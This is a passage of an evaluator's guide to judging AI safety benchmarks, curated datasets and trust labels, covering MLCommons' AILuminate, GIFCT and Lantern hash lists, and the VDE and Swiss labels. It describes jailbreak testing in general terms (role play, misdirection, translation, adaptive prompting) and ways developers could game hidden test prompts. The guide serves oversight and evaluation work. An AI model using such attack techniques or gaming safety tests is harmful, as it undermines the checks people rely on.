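False alarms also affect the top grade. "Excellent" allows at most 12 violations in 12,000 answers. An ensemble that wrongly flags 2% of safe answers would flag 240 answers from a chatbot whose answers were all safe. Ghosh and colleagues deliberately set the threshold beyond what current systems achieve, to encourage progress, but even a perfect system could not meet it if the false-alarm rate is above 0.1%.

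The two error rates are therefore the most useful thing to request from any benchmark with automated judges. A reader can use them to correct a score by subtracting the false-alarm rate, then dividing the result by 100% minus both error rates. In the example, 2.88% minus 2% is 0.88%, and dividing by 88% gives the true 1%. Separate rates for each hazard and each system are best, because the ensemble may judge one company's style of answer more harshly than another's. Ghosh and colleagues also compute an error band for each score and admit that it can span several grades. A buyer choosing between a "Good" and a "Very Good" system should ask whether their bands overlap.

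### Does it measure the harm it names?

AILuminate measures what a chatbot writes in reply to a single typed request. It doesn't measure the model's knowledge, as the Virology Capabilities Test does, or whether anyone comes to harm. Within those limits, most of the definitions in the published standard are sensible. For instance, a chatbot may describe violent crime but may not encourage it or help someone commit it.

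The definition for specialized advice is the weakest. It covers financial, medical, legal and electoral matters, and an answer passes if it contains a disclaimer. Raters are instructed to ignore whether the advice is accurate. A chatbot would pass if it recommended a dangerous dose and added "consult a doctor", but fail if it gave correct advice without a disclaimer. The rule is easy to apply consistently, which is presumably why MLCommons chose it, but a hospital would learn almost nothing from the grade.

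A useless chatbot that refused every request would also score very well, because the score counts only violations. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) mentions XSTest, a benchmark that measures how often a system refuses harmless requests. A buyer could look at both results together. When MLCommons piloted a test that combined pictures with text, some open systems looked safe only because they hadn't understood the question.

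The grades for individual hazards call for some caution because MLCommons files each violation under the category of the prompt. If a prompt about defamation leads a chatbot to explain a fraud, the violation counts as defamation. Ordinary raters may also miss problems that specialists would notice, so MLCommons asked a mental health laboratory at Stanford to review answers about suicide and self-harm. It may use the results in a later version of the benchmark.

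MLCommons openly says that its AILuminate benchmark ignores bias, long conversations and expert attackers, and that it follows US cultural norms. There was no public comment period on the standard. The omission of expert attackers is probably the most serious gap. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used a tool that adapts its prompts to the target, which raised the prompts' success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A good AILuminate grade is therefore evidence about how a model handles unskilled misuse. The French edition of *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes a good result most honestly, as meaning only that the test found no critical weakness.

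### Who wrote the prompts, and can a developer game them?

MLCommons hired three suppliers to write roughly equal shares of the prompts. It started with more than 25 candidates, invited six to submit full proposals, and had six of its members score the proposals. The contracts forbid the suppliers from licensing the prompts to anyone else. This protection is important because a supplier could otherwise sell the same prompts to a developer.

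Suppliers had to record whether a language model had written or translated any part of a prompt, because prompts from a chatbot's own model family may be easier or harder for it than for other chatbots. In an appendix, Ghosh and colleagues list this problem and suggest, as a possible remedy, comparing the scores of systems that helped write prompts with those of systems that did not. An outsider should ask for that comparison.

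The checks on realism were thin. Fifteen volunteers each looked at 30 to 50 prompts, so they saw at most 750 across four languages. None of the prompts came from real malicious users, whose conversations are private. MLCommons therefore cannot claim, and does not claim, that a score of 10% means 10% of harmful requests succeed in practice.

The hidden set protects well against memorisation but less well against a developer who tunes a chatbot to the general style of the test. MLCommons drew the practice and hidden sets at random from one pool, and it allowed suppliers to write some prompts as variants of a common seed. A hidden prompt may therefore closely resemble prompts in the practice set, and training on those would also improve the official score.

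Testing can also leak the hidden prompts, and this is hard to prevent. MLCommons tests many commercial systems through an API, a connection to the company's own servers, so the company receives every hidden prompt and could save it. The appendix to the technical paper mentions this risk, and MLCommons holds reserve prompts that it can swap in if it suspects a problem.

Beyond that, MLCommons relies on rules. Developers may not train a system to refuse the 12 topics selectively. If a company advertises a system's grade, that system must have the same weights, instructions and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. Even accidental violations can lead to a permanent ban. MLCommons checks compliance through technical measures and periodic declarations by developers. Declarations are weak evidence, but a ban would embarrass a company that advertises its grade.

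MLCommons could also easily compare each system's scores on the two sets of prompts. Because both sets come from the same pool, a system that hasn't trained on the practice prompts should score about the same on each. At a violation rate of around 10%, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 0.8 percentage points. A system that does clearly better on the practice prompts has probably trained on them. Equal scores would be less informative, since the two sets are so similar.

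### Can outsiders rerun it?

Outsiders can rerun part of the MLCommons benchmark. Its software, ModelBench, and its written standard are public. According to Ghosh and colleagues, anyone can download a tenth of the 12,000 practice prompts and the rest are available on request, although MLCommons describes the whole set as public. MLCommons keeps the official test prompts and the makeup of the ensemble of models that grades responses secret, so outsiders cannot reproduce an official grade.

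Users therefore have to trust MLCommons on the benchmark's weakest point. An outsider with a modest budget could still test the ensemble indirectly by sending the 1,200 downloadable prompts to a graded chatbot, having people label the answers according to the standard, and comparing the result with the official score. A large difference would suggest false alarms, although it could also mean that the company had updated the chatbot or trained it on the public prompts. It would be better if MLCommons let an independent auditor examine the ensemble under a confidentiality agreement and publish its error rates.

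No independent team seems to have published a replication. The closest thing to an outside review is *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), in which McGregor, Lu and colleagues examined the public documents of 26 benchmarks, including AILuminate, for 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users. They gave each problem a severity between 0 and 1 and started by assuming it was certain to occur. They then gave each benchmark points for safeguards that make the problem less likely or less severe.

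For example, a developer who can run a test as often as it likes can tune a system to it, a risk that McGregor and colleagues rated at 0.8. AILuminate restricts testing on demand, and they judged that this cuts the risk's likelihood by 70%, so AILuminate earned 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common-sense reasoning, earned none. All 26 benchmarks had significant risks in at least one of the five areas the team scored.

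The review isn't independent, however. Six of its eleven authors also worked on AILuminate, and the technical paper for AILuminate contains an early version of the questionnaire. The scores also depend on judgment. When five of the review's authors separately rated another benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of 196 safeguards. The questionnaire is still useful as a checklist, especially where MLCommons answered "no". For example, MLCommons didn't search the web for copies of its prompts or compare them with prompts from systems in real use.

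### May a vendor withhold a bad result?

On its French results page in January 2026, MLCommons listed three systems that met its criteria but that it had left out: Grok 3 from xAI, Hunyuan-TurboS from Tencent and a Nemotron model from NVIDIA. It said that providers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit their results, but didn't say which reason applied to which company. Its Chinese page had the same list in May 2026, even though the Chinese results are anonymous.

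NVIDIA's absence is the most awkward of the three, because its experts sat in the working group and the first author of the technical paper works there. Its absence doesn't prove that the model did badly, since companies may refuse for legal or commercial reasons. But a company that helps design a test and then stays out of the results weakens the case that industry is holding itself to a common standard.

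Sponsors have a milder advantage. For the first release, MLCommons chose Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the four vendors of greatest public interest. It let companies that had sponsored the work choose whether to be included, so a sponsor that expected a poor grade could decline.

Naming the companies that opt out is much better than omitting them silently, because buyers can then ask those companies for their scores. A stricter rule would make companies decide whether to publish before they see their results. Until MLCommons has such a rule, the published results probably make the industry look somewhat safer than it is.

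### The jailbreak draft

In October 2025, MLCommons published a draft test for the expert tricks that the main benchmark leaves out. In the procedure Goel and colleagues describe, a chatbot first answers 1,200 unaltered prompts from the practice set. Software then rewrites every prompt with each attack technique, such as role play, misdirection or translation, and the chatbot answers again. The "resilience gap" is the drop in the share of safe answers.

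Goel and colleagues tested 39 open-weight text systems, which they didn't name. Under attack, the average share of safe answers fell from 80% to 60%. The grades of 35 systems dropped, six of them by two levels, and no system did better than "Good".

The direction of this result is believable, but its size is uncertain. The draft uses a single model as judge. To choose it, Goel and colleagues tested five candidates on 921 examples with known answers, which they had altered with the attack techniques. The candidate they picked missed 17.1% of violations and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe answers. Another showed how hard the trade-off is, wrongly flagging only 1.3% of safe answers but missing 84.8% of violations. MLCommons acknowledges in its FAQ that these error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

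These error rates cannot apply to the original prompts. A judge that flags 29.7% of safe answers would flag at least that share of any chatbot's answers, yet the 39 systems averaged 20.1% before the attacks. Either the judge raises more false alarms when a prompt has been disguised, or the 921 examples were unusually difficult. If the first is true, part of the resilience gap comes from the judge rather than the chatbots. Correcting the 39.9% violation rate measured under attack for the published error rates gives a true rate of about 19%.

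The gap also depends on which attacks the benchmark includes. Goel and colleagues found that two techniques had a large effect and one had almost none, but the benchmark gives all of them equal weight, so adding more weak attacks would shrink the gap. MLCommons keeps the techniques secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot check whether the selection is realistic.

MLCommons planned to release v1.0, with named systems and a more accurate judge, in the first quarter of 2026. In June 2026, its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* still showed the anonymous draft results, and MLCommons still listed a better judge among its future plans. Buyers cannot yet use this benchmark to find out how well a particular chatbot withstands expert attacks.

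### Does anyone maintain it and use it?

The delay is one of several signs that MLCommons finds it hard to keep up. All 15 systems on the English results page in September 2025 dated from 2024. The French page listed grades for only three systems by January 2026, and its list of limitations still referred to hazards missing from "v0.5". The Chinese version was still a demonstration in May 2026. MLCommons has nevertheless continued to expand the programme. Its *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes work on tests for AI agents and for systems that handle images. MLCommons also requires companies to call results from retired versions obsolete. Volunteers may prefer new projects to retesting, but buyers need grades for the models on sale today.

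Most safety benchmarks probably get less care than this. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks on subjects including mental health, bias and toxicity. Four worked in industry and one in academia. The video interviews lasted about an hour each and took place between November 2025 and January 2026. Three of the researchers then coded the transcripts for common themes.

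Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. The others had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to, although they knew that benchmarks become outdated as prompts leak into training data and ideas of harm change. They blamed the cost and the lack of incentive. One had meant to maintain his benchmark, but he never learned whether anyone was using it and gave up.

The participants from industry did not use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations, which is worrying for anyone who hopes that benchmarks influence companies. They relied on internal methods that they could continually adapt, such as user logs, user feedback and deliberate attacks on their own systems. One participant thought that companies often publicise safety benchmarks for PR, and another worried that the benchmarks give developers a false sense of safety.

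Five interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Li and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks and social media, and they acknowledge that people may describe their work flatteringly, though most of these interviewees admitted to neglecting it. The study also didn't evaluate AILuminate, which, unlike a small research team, has a permanent organisation, paid contractors and reserve prompts. These resources make maintenance possible, but they don't show that developers consult the grades before releasing a model. An official who wants to cite AILuminate should ask the companies in the results table whether a grade has ever changed a release decision.

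The only participant who updated his benchmark also estimated an expiration date for each dataset he published. MLCommons could do the same for its grades, and a buyer can write an expiration date into a contract without waiting for MLCommons to set one.

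## Judging a curated dataset

A benchmark's prompts are a dataset. Consortia also release datasets for other purposes, such as text for training AI models and lists for recognising known abuse images. Curating a dataset means choosing what goes into it and keeping it fit for use, which usually takes seven steps:

1. Choosing sources. Whatever the sources lack, the dataset will lack too.
2. Clearing rights, which means finding out who owns the material and getting permission to share it.
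3. Filtering out duplicates, private details and harmful content.
4. Labelling each item, for instance as harmful or harmless.
5. Documenting what the data contains, where it came from and what it is suitable for.
6. Releasing the data, which includes deciding who may use it and on what terms.
7. Correcting or removing bad items and telling people who already have a copy.

Corrections come too late for users who have already trained a model on the dataset. Deleting an item doesn't remove what the model learned from it, so getting the earlier steps right matters a great deal.

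### Open data for training

The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, runs the Open Trusted Data Initiative, which it announced at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The initiative aims to build a catalogue of datasets with clear licences and a documented history for developers to use in training or adapting AI models.

In *Contribute to the Future of AI with Open, Trusted Data!*, the AI Alliance uses "trusted" narrowly, to mean that a dataset's provenance (its origin and history) and governance are clear. A trusted dataset may still contain hate speech, provided that its description warns users. That is a sensible way to run a catalogue, but a buyer would be mistaken to read "trusted" as "safe".

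The AI Alliance requires contributors to affirm that they own the data or have the owner's permission to release it under CDLA Permissive 2.0, a licence that lets others use it without restriction. It limits how much web-crawled data it accepts, because a crawl mixes material with many owners and licences, and the tools for sorting it are not ready. Yet Common Crawl, the best-known public collector of web pages, is a contributor. An evaluator should ask which of Common Crawl's data the AI Alliance accepted and how it checked that data.

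The project is small and unfinished. The AI Alliance's *Open Trusted Data Catalog* on Hugging Face had 38 items and was labeled "WIP" (work in progress), and the specification that datasets must meet started as a draft v0.1. In March 2026, more than a year after the launch, the Alliance's page still said "coming soon" where the steering committee and maintainers should have been named, so anyone who found a faulty dataset could not tell from that page who was responsible for removing it.

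### Records of where data came from

Other consortia write rules for describing data rather than collect it. The Data & Trust Alliance, whose members are mostly large companies that use data, proposed eight standards in *Data Provenance Standards* (2023). Under these standards, a dataset's record should state its source, legal rights, privacy protections, date, type, method of generation, intended use and lineage (the earlier datasets it was made from). Each record also gets a unique identifier. Content credentials serve a similar purpose for individual images and videos.

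In March 2025 the standards body OASIS Open announced a committee to turn version 1.0.0 of the Data & Trust Alliance's data provenance standards into a formal standard (*OASIS to Advance Global Adoption of Data & Trust Alliance's Data Provenance*). Its chairs came from Cisco, IBM and Microsoft. That June the Alliance gave the committee a spreadsheet as an early prototype for recording provenance information. IBM has tested the standards in its own process for approving data, but it also helped write them, so a test by a company that had no part in the drafting would be better evidence that they work.

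MLCommons developed Croissant, a format that lets software read a dataset's description. According to *Croissant* (2024), publishers can add this description without changing the data, and the repositories Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML support the format. MLCommons published version 1.1 in January 2026 (*Croissant Format Specification*). According to the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, publishers can now include terms of use that an AI agent checks before it takes the data.

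More than 800,000 datasets on Hugging Face alone have Croissant records, by the Open Data Institute's count. Hugging Face and Kaggle generate these records automatically, as slides from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS show, so having a record isn't evidence that a dataset's publisher was careful. If the uploader guessed the licence, the record repeats the guess, and an AI agent that checks the record could approve data it has no right to use.

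### Fingerprints of abusive and terrorist material

Consortia cannot release images of child abuse or terrorist killings, so they share hashes instead. A hash is a number computed from a file, and a company can compare hashes to find a known image without receiving the image itself. Changing a single pixel completely changes a cryptographic hash. Perceptual hashes of similar images are mathematically close, as GIFCT explains in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*. They can therefore catch a cropped or recompressed copy, but they take more computing power.

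AI developers can use lists of hashes of known abuse images to remove those images from training data, or to check whether a model has reproduced one. The lists are much less useful against new AI-made images, which aren't listed until somebody finds and hashes them.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which four technology companies founded in 2017, runs a database of terrorist and violent extremist material. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the database held about 2.4 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct items at the end of 2025. Nearly all the items were images and videos, and there are more hashes than items because one video can circulate in many versions. Only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement have access. The list of users has 23 company and product names, including Google, Meta and Microsoft,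 though some of the 23 were still connecting to the database. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025 but isn't on that list. GIFCT describes the database as a way to check what users upload, so a developer that claims to screen training data with it should explain how.

The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse, runs a similar programme called Lantern. Its members share "signals", which can be hashes, web addresses, account details, keywords or prompts people type into AI systems. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 983,602 signals shared that year, including 369,230 hashes. By the end of the year, 31 companies had enrolled. Applicants must sign a legal agreement and have staff who can investigate signals by hand.

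Only 5,641 of the year's signals, or 0.6%, concerned AI-related abuse material, up from 327 in 2024. All of them were web addresses, mostly for "nudify" apps that turn ordinary photos into fake nudes, and all came from social media companies. A developer could use these addresses to block such services, but not to recognise AI-made abuse images in a training set. The Tech Coalition plans to bring in more companies that offer AI products in 2026.

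### Checking origin, licence and overlap with tests

For an open dataset, an evaluator can pick items at random, trace each one to its first publisher and read the licence there. If 60 items all check out, the evaluator can be reasonably confident that less than about 5% of the collection is faulty. The evaluator has to draw the sample, because a curator would naturally offer the best-documented items.

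A good test case is the structured data from the English and French editions of Wikipedia that the AI Alliance added to its catalogue. Wikipedia's text has a share-alike licence, which requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to use the same terms. The CDLA Permissive licence has no such requirement, so a company that wants to publish an adapted copy should check which licence applies.

Training data should also exclude the tests later used to evaluate the models, because a developer could otherwise train on the questions without knowing it. The AI Alliance's *Our Key Contributors and Their Datasets* includes two datasets made for testing AI models. Social Stigma Q&A, from IBM, tests for bias against stigmatised groups, and do-not-answer tests for willingness to answer harmful questions. Both belong in a catalogue of open data, but a developer who trains on everything in the catalogue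 would spoil both tests.

An evaluator can look for overlap by searching the dataset for long runs of words that also appear in well-known tests. This misses paraphrases and translations, and it doesn't work when the evaluator can't see the test questions. For example, only MLCommons can check a dataset against AILuminate's hidden prompts. Curators can make overlap less likely by stating in the record's intended-use field that test data is unsuitable for training.

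### How accurate are the labels?

Curators often report how often two annotators agreed. The figure can sound much better than it is when harmful items are rare. Suppose two people each label the same 1,000 posts and agree on 90% of them:

| | Second annotator: harmful | Second annotator: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: harmful | 50 | 50 |
| First annotator: harmless | 50 | 850 |

Each annotator marked 100 posts, or 10%, as harmful. If they had done so at random, they would both have marked 1% of posts as harmful (10% of 10%) and 81% as harmless (90% of 90%), so they would have agreed on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got:

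kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.44 is mediocre. In the table, when one annotator called a post harmful, the other agreed only half the time. A curator would remove 50 posts if both annotators had to mark a post, and 150 if one mark were enough.

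Kappa also depends on how common harmful items are. If each annotator had marked half the posts as harmful, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80, so it is best to ask for the full table. A high kappa shows only that the annotators were consistent with each other. Two people who don't know a piece of slang can agree that a threat that uses it is harmless. To measure accuracy, the curator needs specialists to label a sample again without seeing the first labels.

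GIFCT's members can comment on each other's hashes, and GIFCT reports that the vast majority of comments agreed with the labels. Only about 2% of hashes, roughly 48,000, had any comments. That would be a large enough sample if GIFCT had chosen the hashes at random, but members choose what to comment on. They also respond to an existing label, which makes agreeing easy. If most entries belong in the database, a member that clicked "agree" every time would usually be right, so high agreement is weak evidence of careful checking.

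Some labels need more judgment than others. About 76% of GIFCT's labels for types of behaviour concern the glorification of terrorist acts, and 2% concern imminent, credible threats. People will disagree far more about what counts as glorification than about whether a video shows a particular shooting. GIFCT's database would be easier to judge if GIFCT published how often reviewers agree on each label.

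The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, has a stricter process. According to the IWF's *All-time hash data*, a person grades every image and video, and a separate team reviews the grades for consistency. The IWF assessed 514,831 items in 2025, of which 317,101 were new, so human review is possible at scale. Human review takes more resources for an evolving category like extremism, where reviewers need to know the groups and languages involved.

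### Which groups and languages are missing?

A narrow definition can skew a dataset, as GIFCT's early choices show. GIFCT's *Taxonomy Report 2021* (2021) says that the founding companies, to find common ground, agreed to include only material from organisations on a United Nations sanctions list. Nearly all the hashes therefore related to al-Qaeda, the Taliban, the Islamic State and similar groups, while manifestos by far-right attackers did not qualify. An AI developer that used the hashes to clean its training data at that time would have removed material from the listed groups but left the far-right manifestos in.

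GIFCT has since added attackers' own videos and manifestos, as well as labels based on behaviour. GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) still requires material that qualifies by behaviour to come from a non-governmental group with a hateful core ideology and a recognisable sign, such as a logo or slogan. These conditions help keep out ordinary political speech, but they also exclude atrocities filmed by state forces.

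The number of hashes is a poor guide to coverage. About 13% of GIFCT's hashes are labeled with a specific attack, and four attacks account for 95% of those. A killing in Udaipur, India, has about 120,000 hashes, while a shooting at a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, has three. The difference probably has more to do with how widely people copied and edited the videos than with how serious the attacks were.

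GIFCT breaks its hashes down by behaviour and by attack, but not by language. The Tech Coalition breaks Lantern's signals down by type of abuse and type of platform. Neither breakdown shows whether a user who writes in Arabic or Tamil is more likely to be wrongly matched. The Global Network Initiative, in *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight*, warns that wrongful enforcement falls more heavily on Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and speakers of minority languages. More data in neglected languages will help only if the labels are good, so an evaluator should ask for error rates by language as well as the number of items. An evaluator should also ask for the error rate of the Korean-language tool for detecting grooming, which the Tech Coalition built from more than 4 million items, according to its *2025 Year in review*.

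### Removal and upkeep

A person who finds their photo or writing in an open dataset needs an address to write to and a deadline for an answer. The curator also needs a way to alert people who have already downloaded the dataset. Version numbers help too, because they let developers state which version they used.

For a secret list, the evaluator has to rely on counts of removals, which are hard to interpret. Companies deleted 44,210 signals from Lantern in 2025, of which 24,905 were hashes. Some had reached the end of their permitted storage period, while others may have been mistakes. The Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of a deleted signal, so it cannot tell how many deletions corrected errors. Recording a reason would take almost no effort and would not identify anyone. GIFCT lists four reasons why members remove hashes, including a second look at the content and the expiry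 of their right to store it, but gives no numbers for each.

In Lantern, only the company that uploaded a signal can delete it. This prevents companies from deleting each other's signals, but it also leaves errors in place if the uploader loses interest. GIFCT may have a similar problem with X, a founding member that was listed as a user of the database in 2024 and left GIFCT in 2025. An evaluator should ask who can now correct any hashes that X added.

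GIFCT's total grew by about 123,500 hashes in 2025, but the number of distinct items was about 408,000, the same as in GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025). Much of the growth may therefore have been new versions of known material, which help catch copies but hardly widen coverage. GIFCT also reports that members added 123,500 hashes, which can match the growth in the total only if members removed almost none.

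Lantern's results raise similar questions. Companies credited it with action against 31,504 accounts in 2025, down from 102,082 in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. The Tech Coalition cautions that such changes partly reflect how companies track and report results, which is voluntary. But it also plans to favour signals about recent events, because companies have often already dealt with older ones.

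Its figures also contain errors. The 2025 Lantern report elsewhere gives the number of accounts as 31,485. The Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report* swaps two other figures, listing 27,646 as the number of pieces of content instead of web addresses. These errors are harmless in themselves, but they suggest that nobody compared the two reports before publication.

### What outside reviewers have examined

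The Tech Coalition commissioned Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy with corporate members, to assess how Lantern affects human rights. In its *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program*, BSR used a method based on the United Nations' guiding principles for business and looked at risks to privacy, free expression and equal treatment. Ten companies were taking part in Lantern at the time.

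BSR's most troubling finding concerns people flagged by mistake. If several companies close someone's accounts because of the same bad signal, that person has to appeal to each company separately. Companies might also fail to explain their decisions or to delete the signal afterwards. BSR warned that unclear definitions could let Lantern spread beyond its purpose. It recommended a quality-assurance process, an advisory board and closer monitoring of non-English use. It also suggested that the Tech Coalition look into third-party audits and access for trusted researchers once the programme had matured.

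The Tech Coalition published a response in May 2024. Its 2025 Lantern report describes safeguards including manual reviews before a company uploads a signal and before one acts on it, and yearly compliance checks, which all 30 eligible companies passed. The report does not mention an outside audit of the signals or any access for researchers. Companies have shared two million signals since the launch, so the programme should be mature enough for both.

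BSR did two more reviews in 2025. One covered signals about AI-made abuse material, which BSR expected to increase the number of cases and to involve more offenders who are themselves minors. That year the Tech Coalition also introduced extra checks for signals about minors and began limiting who receives those signals. The other review covered banks and payment companies, where a false match could cause someone to lose access to financial services.

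BSR also assessed GIFCT, in 2021. In its *Transparency Report 2022* (2022), GIFCT cited a new human rights policy as progress on BSR's recommendations. It later linked the addition of two elected board members for 2026 to the same assessment, but both seats went to companies, Discord and Twitch. BSR has since trained GIFCT's members and reviewed applicants for it. Repeat work gives BSR useful knowledge of both programmes but also a reason to stay on good terms with them.

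In 2024 GIFCT asked START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, to help review its rules for including material in its database. A working group planned to meet about five times between April and October and to consult members and outside experts. START then wrote recommendations on transparency and accuracy, which GIFCT (2025) promised to implement during 2025. In its account of the database for that year, GIFCT doesn't specify which recommendations it carried out.

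These reviews covered rules, risks and procedures. As far as the published accounts show, none of them involved checking a random sample of entries to count how many were wrong.

### Judging data that must stay secret

Consortia have good reasons to keep the lists closed. In most countries almost no one may legally possess child abuse images, and offenders who knew which keywords a company searches for could avoid them. BSR raised this second concern when it discussed what Lantern should publish. But publishing an error rate wouldn't help offenders avoid detection. A consortium can also safely publish its criteria, its annotators' agreement on a random sample, the reasons for deletions and the number of successful appeals.

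A confidential audit could estimate the most important missing figure, the share of items that don't belong in the dataset. An auditor would draw 1,000 distinct items at random, have two reviewers label them without seeing the existing labels, and publish the result. If the share were 5%, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points either way. The auditor should sample items rather than hashes, because otherwise versions of the Udaipur video would make up about a twentieth of the sample. For abuse images, the reviewers would have to come from a body with legal permission to view them, such as the IWF.

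Some entries may be impossible to audit, because nobody can turn a hash back into a picture, GIFCT stores no originals, and members delete theirs when their storage period ends. The auditor should report how many entries it could not check, and the consortium should consider removing old entries that nobody can verify.

Outsiders can also test a list without seeing its contents. They could give a member company a set of lawful files that resemble listed ones, such as news footage of attacks and recordings by human rights groups, and ask how many match. The IWF could check its newly found images against the list and report the share already listed, which would show how much the list misses. Neither test works well for web addresses, which made up 58% of Lantern's signals in 2025, because the page at an address can change quickly. An auditor would have to check addresses within days of their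 upload.

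## Judging a trust label

Trust labels are for buyers who won't read a benchmark's technical paper or trace a dataset to its sources, which is most buyers. A label shows the result of an assessment but not the work behind it, so two labels that look equally official can come from very different amounts of checking.

Some trust labels describe an AI product, and others describe how a single image, video or sound recording was made. A product label can mislead because its criteria are weak or its auditor is lenient. An image label can be accurate and still never reach the viewer.

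### A German label with seven grades

In April 2022 VDE, Germany's association for electrical, electronic and information technologies, published the specification for its AI Trust Label, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022). It is a "VDE SPEC", which a consortium can write without involving everyone who has a stake in the subject, and VDE released no draft before publication. Bosch and the Digital Trust Forum initiated the project. Of the project group's 17 experts, ten came from BASF, Siemens, SAP and TÜV Süd, and the other seven came from universities, research institutes and iRights.Lab. TÜV Süd sells inspections and certificates, so it stands to gain if buyers demand audited labels.

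The scheme rates a product on five "values": transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Every value has criteria, every criterion has indicators, and every indicator has observables, which are descriptions of what an assessor might find. For example, transparency has a criterion on dataset documentation, and one of its indicators is whether the maker has documented where the data came from. The maker gets an A for a structured datasheet that covers who collected the data and how they collected and handled it. General remarks about the data's origin get a lower letter, and no documentation gets a G.

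The product receives five letter grades and no overall grade, so a buyer who cares most about privacy can look at the privacy grade alone. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the scheme in an online catalogue of AI tools. Its entry, *AI Trust Standard & Label*, describes the A to G format as deliberately similar to the energy labels consumers already know.

A fridge gets its energy grade from measured electricity use, whereas many of the German indicators are graded on paperwork. One indicator covers whether users know how long they will receive security updates, and a maker gets an A by shipping that information with the product. A maker that promised six months would get the same A as one that promised ten years. Other indicators are more demanding. An A on failure handling requires redundancy, a fallback such as a kill switch, an alert system, a log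 that survives a failure, and a secure way to fail and recover.

Hauschke and Hildebrandt set no minimum grade, and the grades don't account for how risky the product is, so a product with five Gs could legitimately carry the label. That is fine for a scale, provided that buyers read the grades and decide for themselves what they will accept, such as at least a B for privacy. If a supplier says only that its product "has the AI Trust Label", buyers can't tell how it was graded.

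### How an average can hide a failure

To combine the indicators, an assessor turns each letter into a score, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G. The assessor then averages the scores, rounds the result and turns it back into a letter.

Suppose a criterion has four indicators and a product gets three As and one G. The average is (0 + 0 + 0 + 6) / 4 = 1.5, which rounds to 2, so the criterion gets a C. If the worst indicator set the grade, the criterion would get a G.

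Two kinds of indicator can override the average. A "negative anchor" is a necessary condition, and a G on it gives the whole criterion a G. A "positive anchor" is a sufficient condition, and an A on it gives the whole criterion an A unless a negative anchor has already failed. The same four letters can therefore produce three different grades:

| Status of the indicators | Grade for the criterion |
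|---|---|
| All four are ordinary | C |
| The G is on a negative anchor | G |
| One of the As is on a positive anchor, and no negative anchor has failed | A |

The C also depends on whether better grades get lower or higher numbers. If an A counted as 7 and a G as 1, the average would be 5.5, halfway between B and C, and would round up to a B. The instruction to round "to the next integer" is also ambiguous, so two honest assessors could put different letters on the label. Hauschke and Hildebrandt's example rounds 0.5 to 1, which fits both ordinary rounding and always rounding up. With four As and one G, the average is 1.2, so ordinary rounding gives a B and always rounding up gives a C.

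The assessor then averages the criteria to get the letter for each value, and at this stage there are no anchors. Transparency has four criteria. If a product fails a necessary condition in one of them, the anchor gives that criterion a G, but if the other three have an A, the average is again 1.5 and the transparency grade is C. The buyer sees only the grade for the value, which mostly hides the failure.

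An assessor can also leave out certain indicators that don't apply, such as privacy questions about a system that uses no personal data. That is sensible, but leaving out the G in the first example would turn the C into an A, and a maker that grades its own product also decides which indicators apply.

Averages suit questions where a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another. They suit safety badly, because excellent documentation doesn't help people harmed by an unprotected system. Hauschke and Hildebrandt apparently accept this for products with several components. If a product uses one well-documented dataset and one undocumented one, its grade for that indicator is based on the worse dataset. Instead of relying on averages, buyers can ask for the letter grade on every indicator and a list of the indicators the assessor skipped, both of which a supplier will already have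 if it has done the assessment.

### Looking for products with the label

The scheme is still available, but there is little sign that anyone uses it. In April 2026 the OECD's catalogue listed no use cases for it. In July 2026 VDE still offered the specification for free but named no product that carries the label. VDE was also promoting audits and a seal from an organisation called AIQ, a separate voluntary standard for low-risk AI called MISSION KI, and its own advice for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act. A buyer who hears that a product has "the VDE label" should ask which of these the supplier means.

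The catalogue entry is not an endorsement either, since the OECD states there that it has neither vetted nor endorsed the tools it lists. Even *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI labels affect trust, mistakenly describes the scheme as one that the OECD is developing.

A joint French and German label seems to have got no further than a plan. ActuIA, a French AI news site, reported that VDE's consortium had signed a memorandum with Confiance.ai, a French programme of nearly 50 partners, including Airbus, Renault and Thales. They intended to create a common label during 2023 and eventually extend it to the rest of Europe. VDE's 2026 overview of its work on trustworthy AI does not include such a label. Until somebody can name a product that has earned the label, an evaluator should treat the plan only as evidence that large companies agreed on an aim.

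### The Swiss label and its auditor

The Swiss Digital Trust Label has actual holders. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation in Geneva, started work on it in 2020 and launched it in January 2022. It covers digital services with or without AI. Unlike the German scheme, it is pass or fail. A service has to meet every criterion, so a strong result on security can't offset a weak one on fairness.

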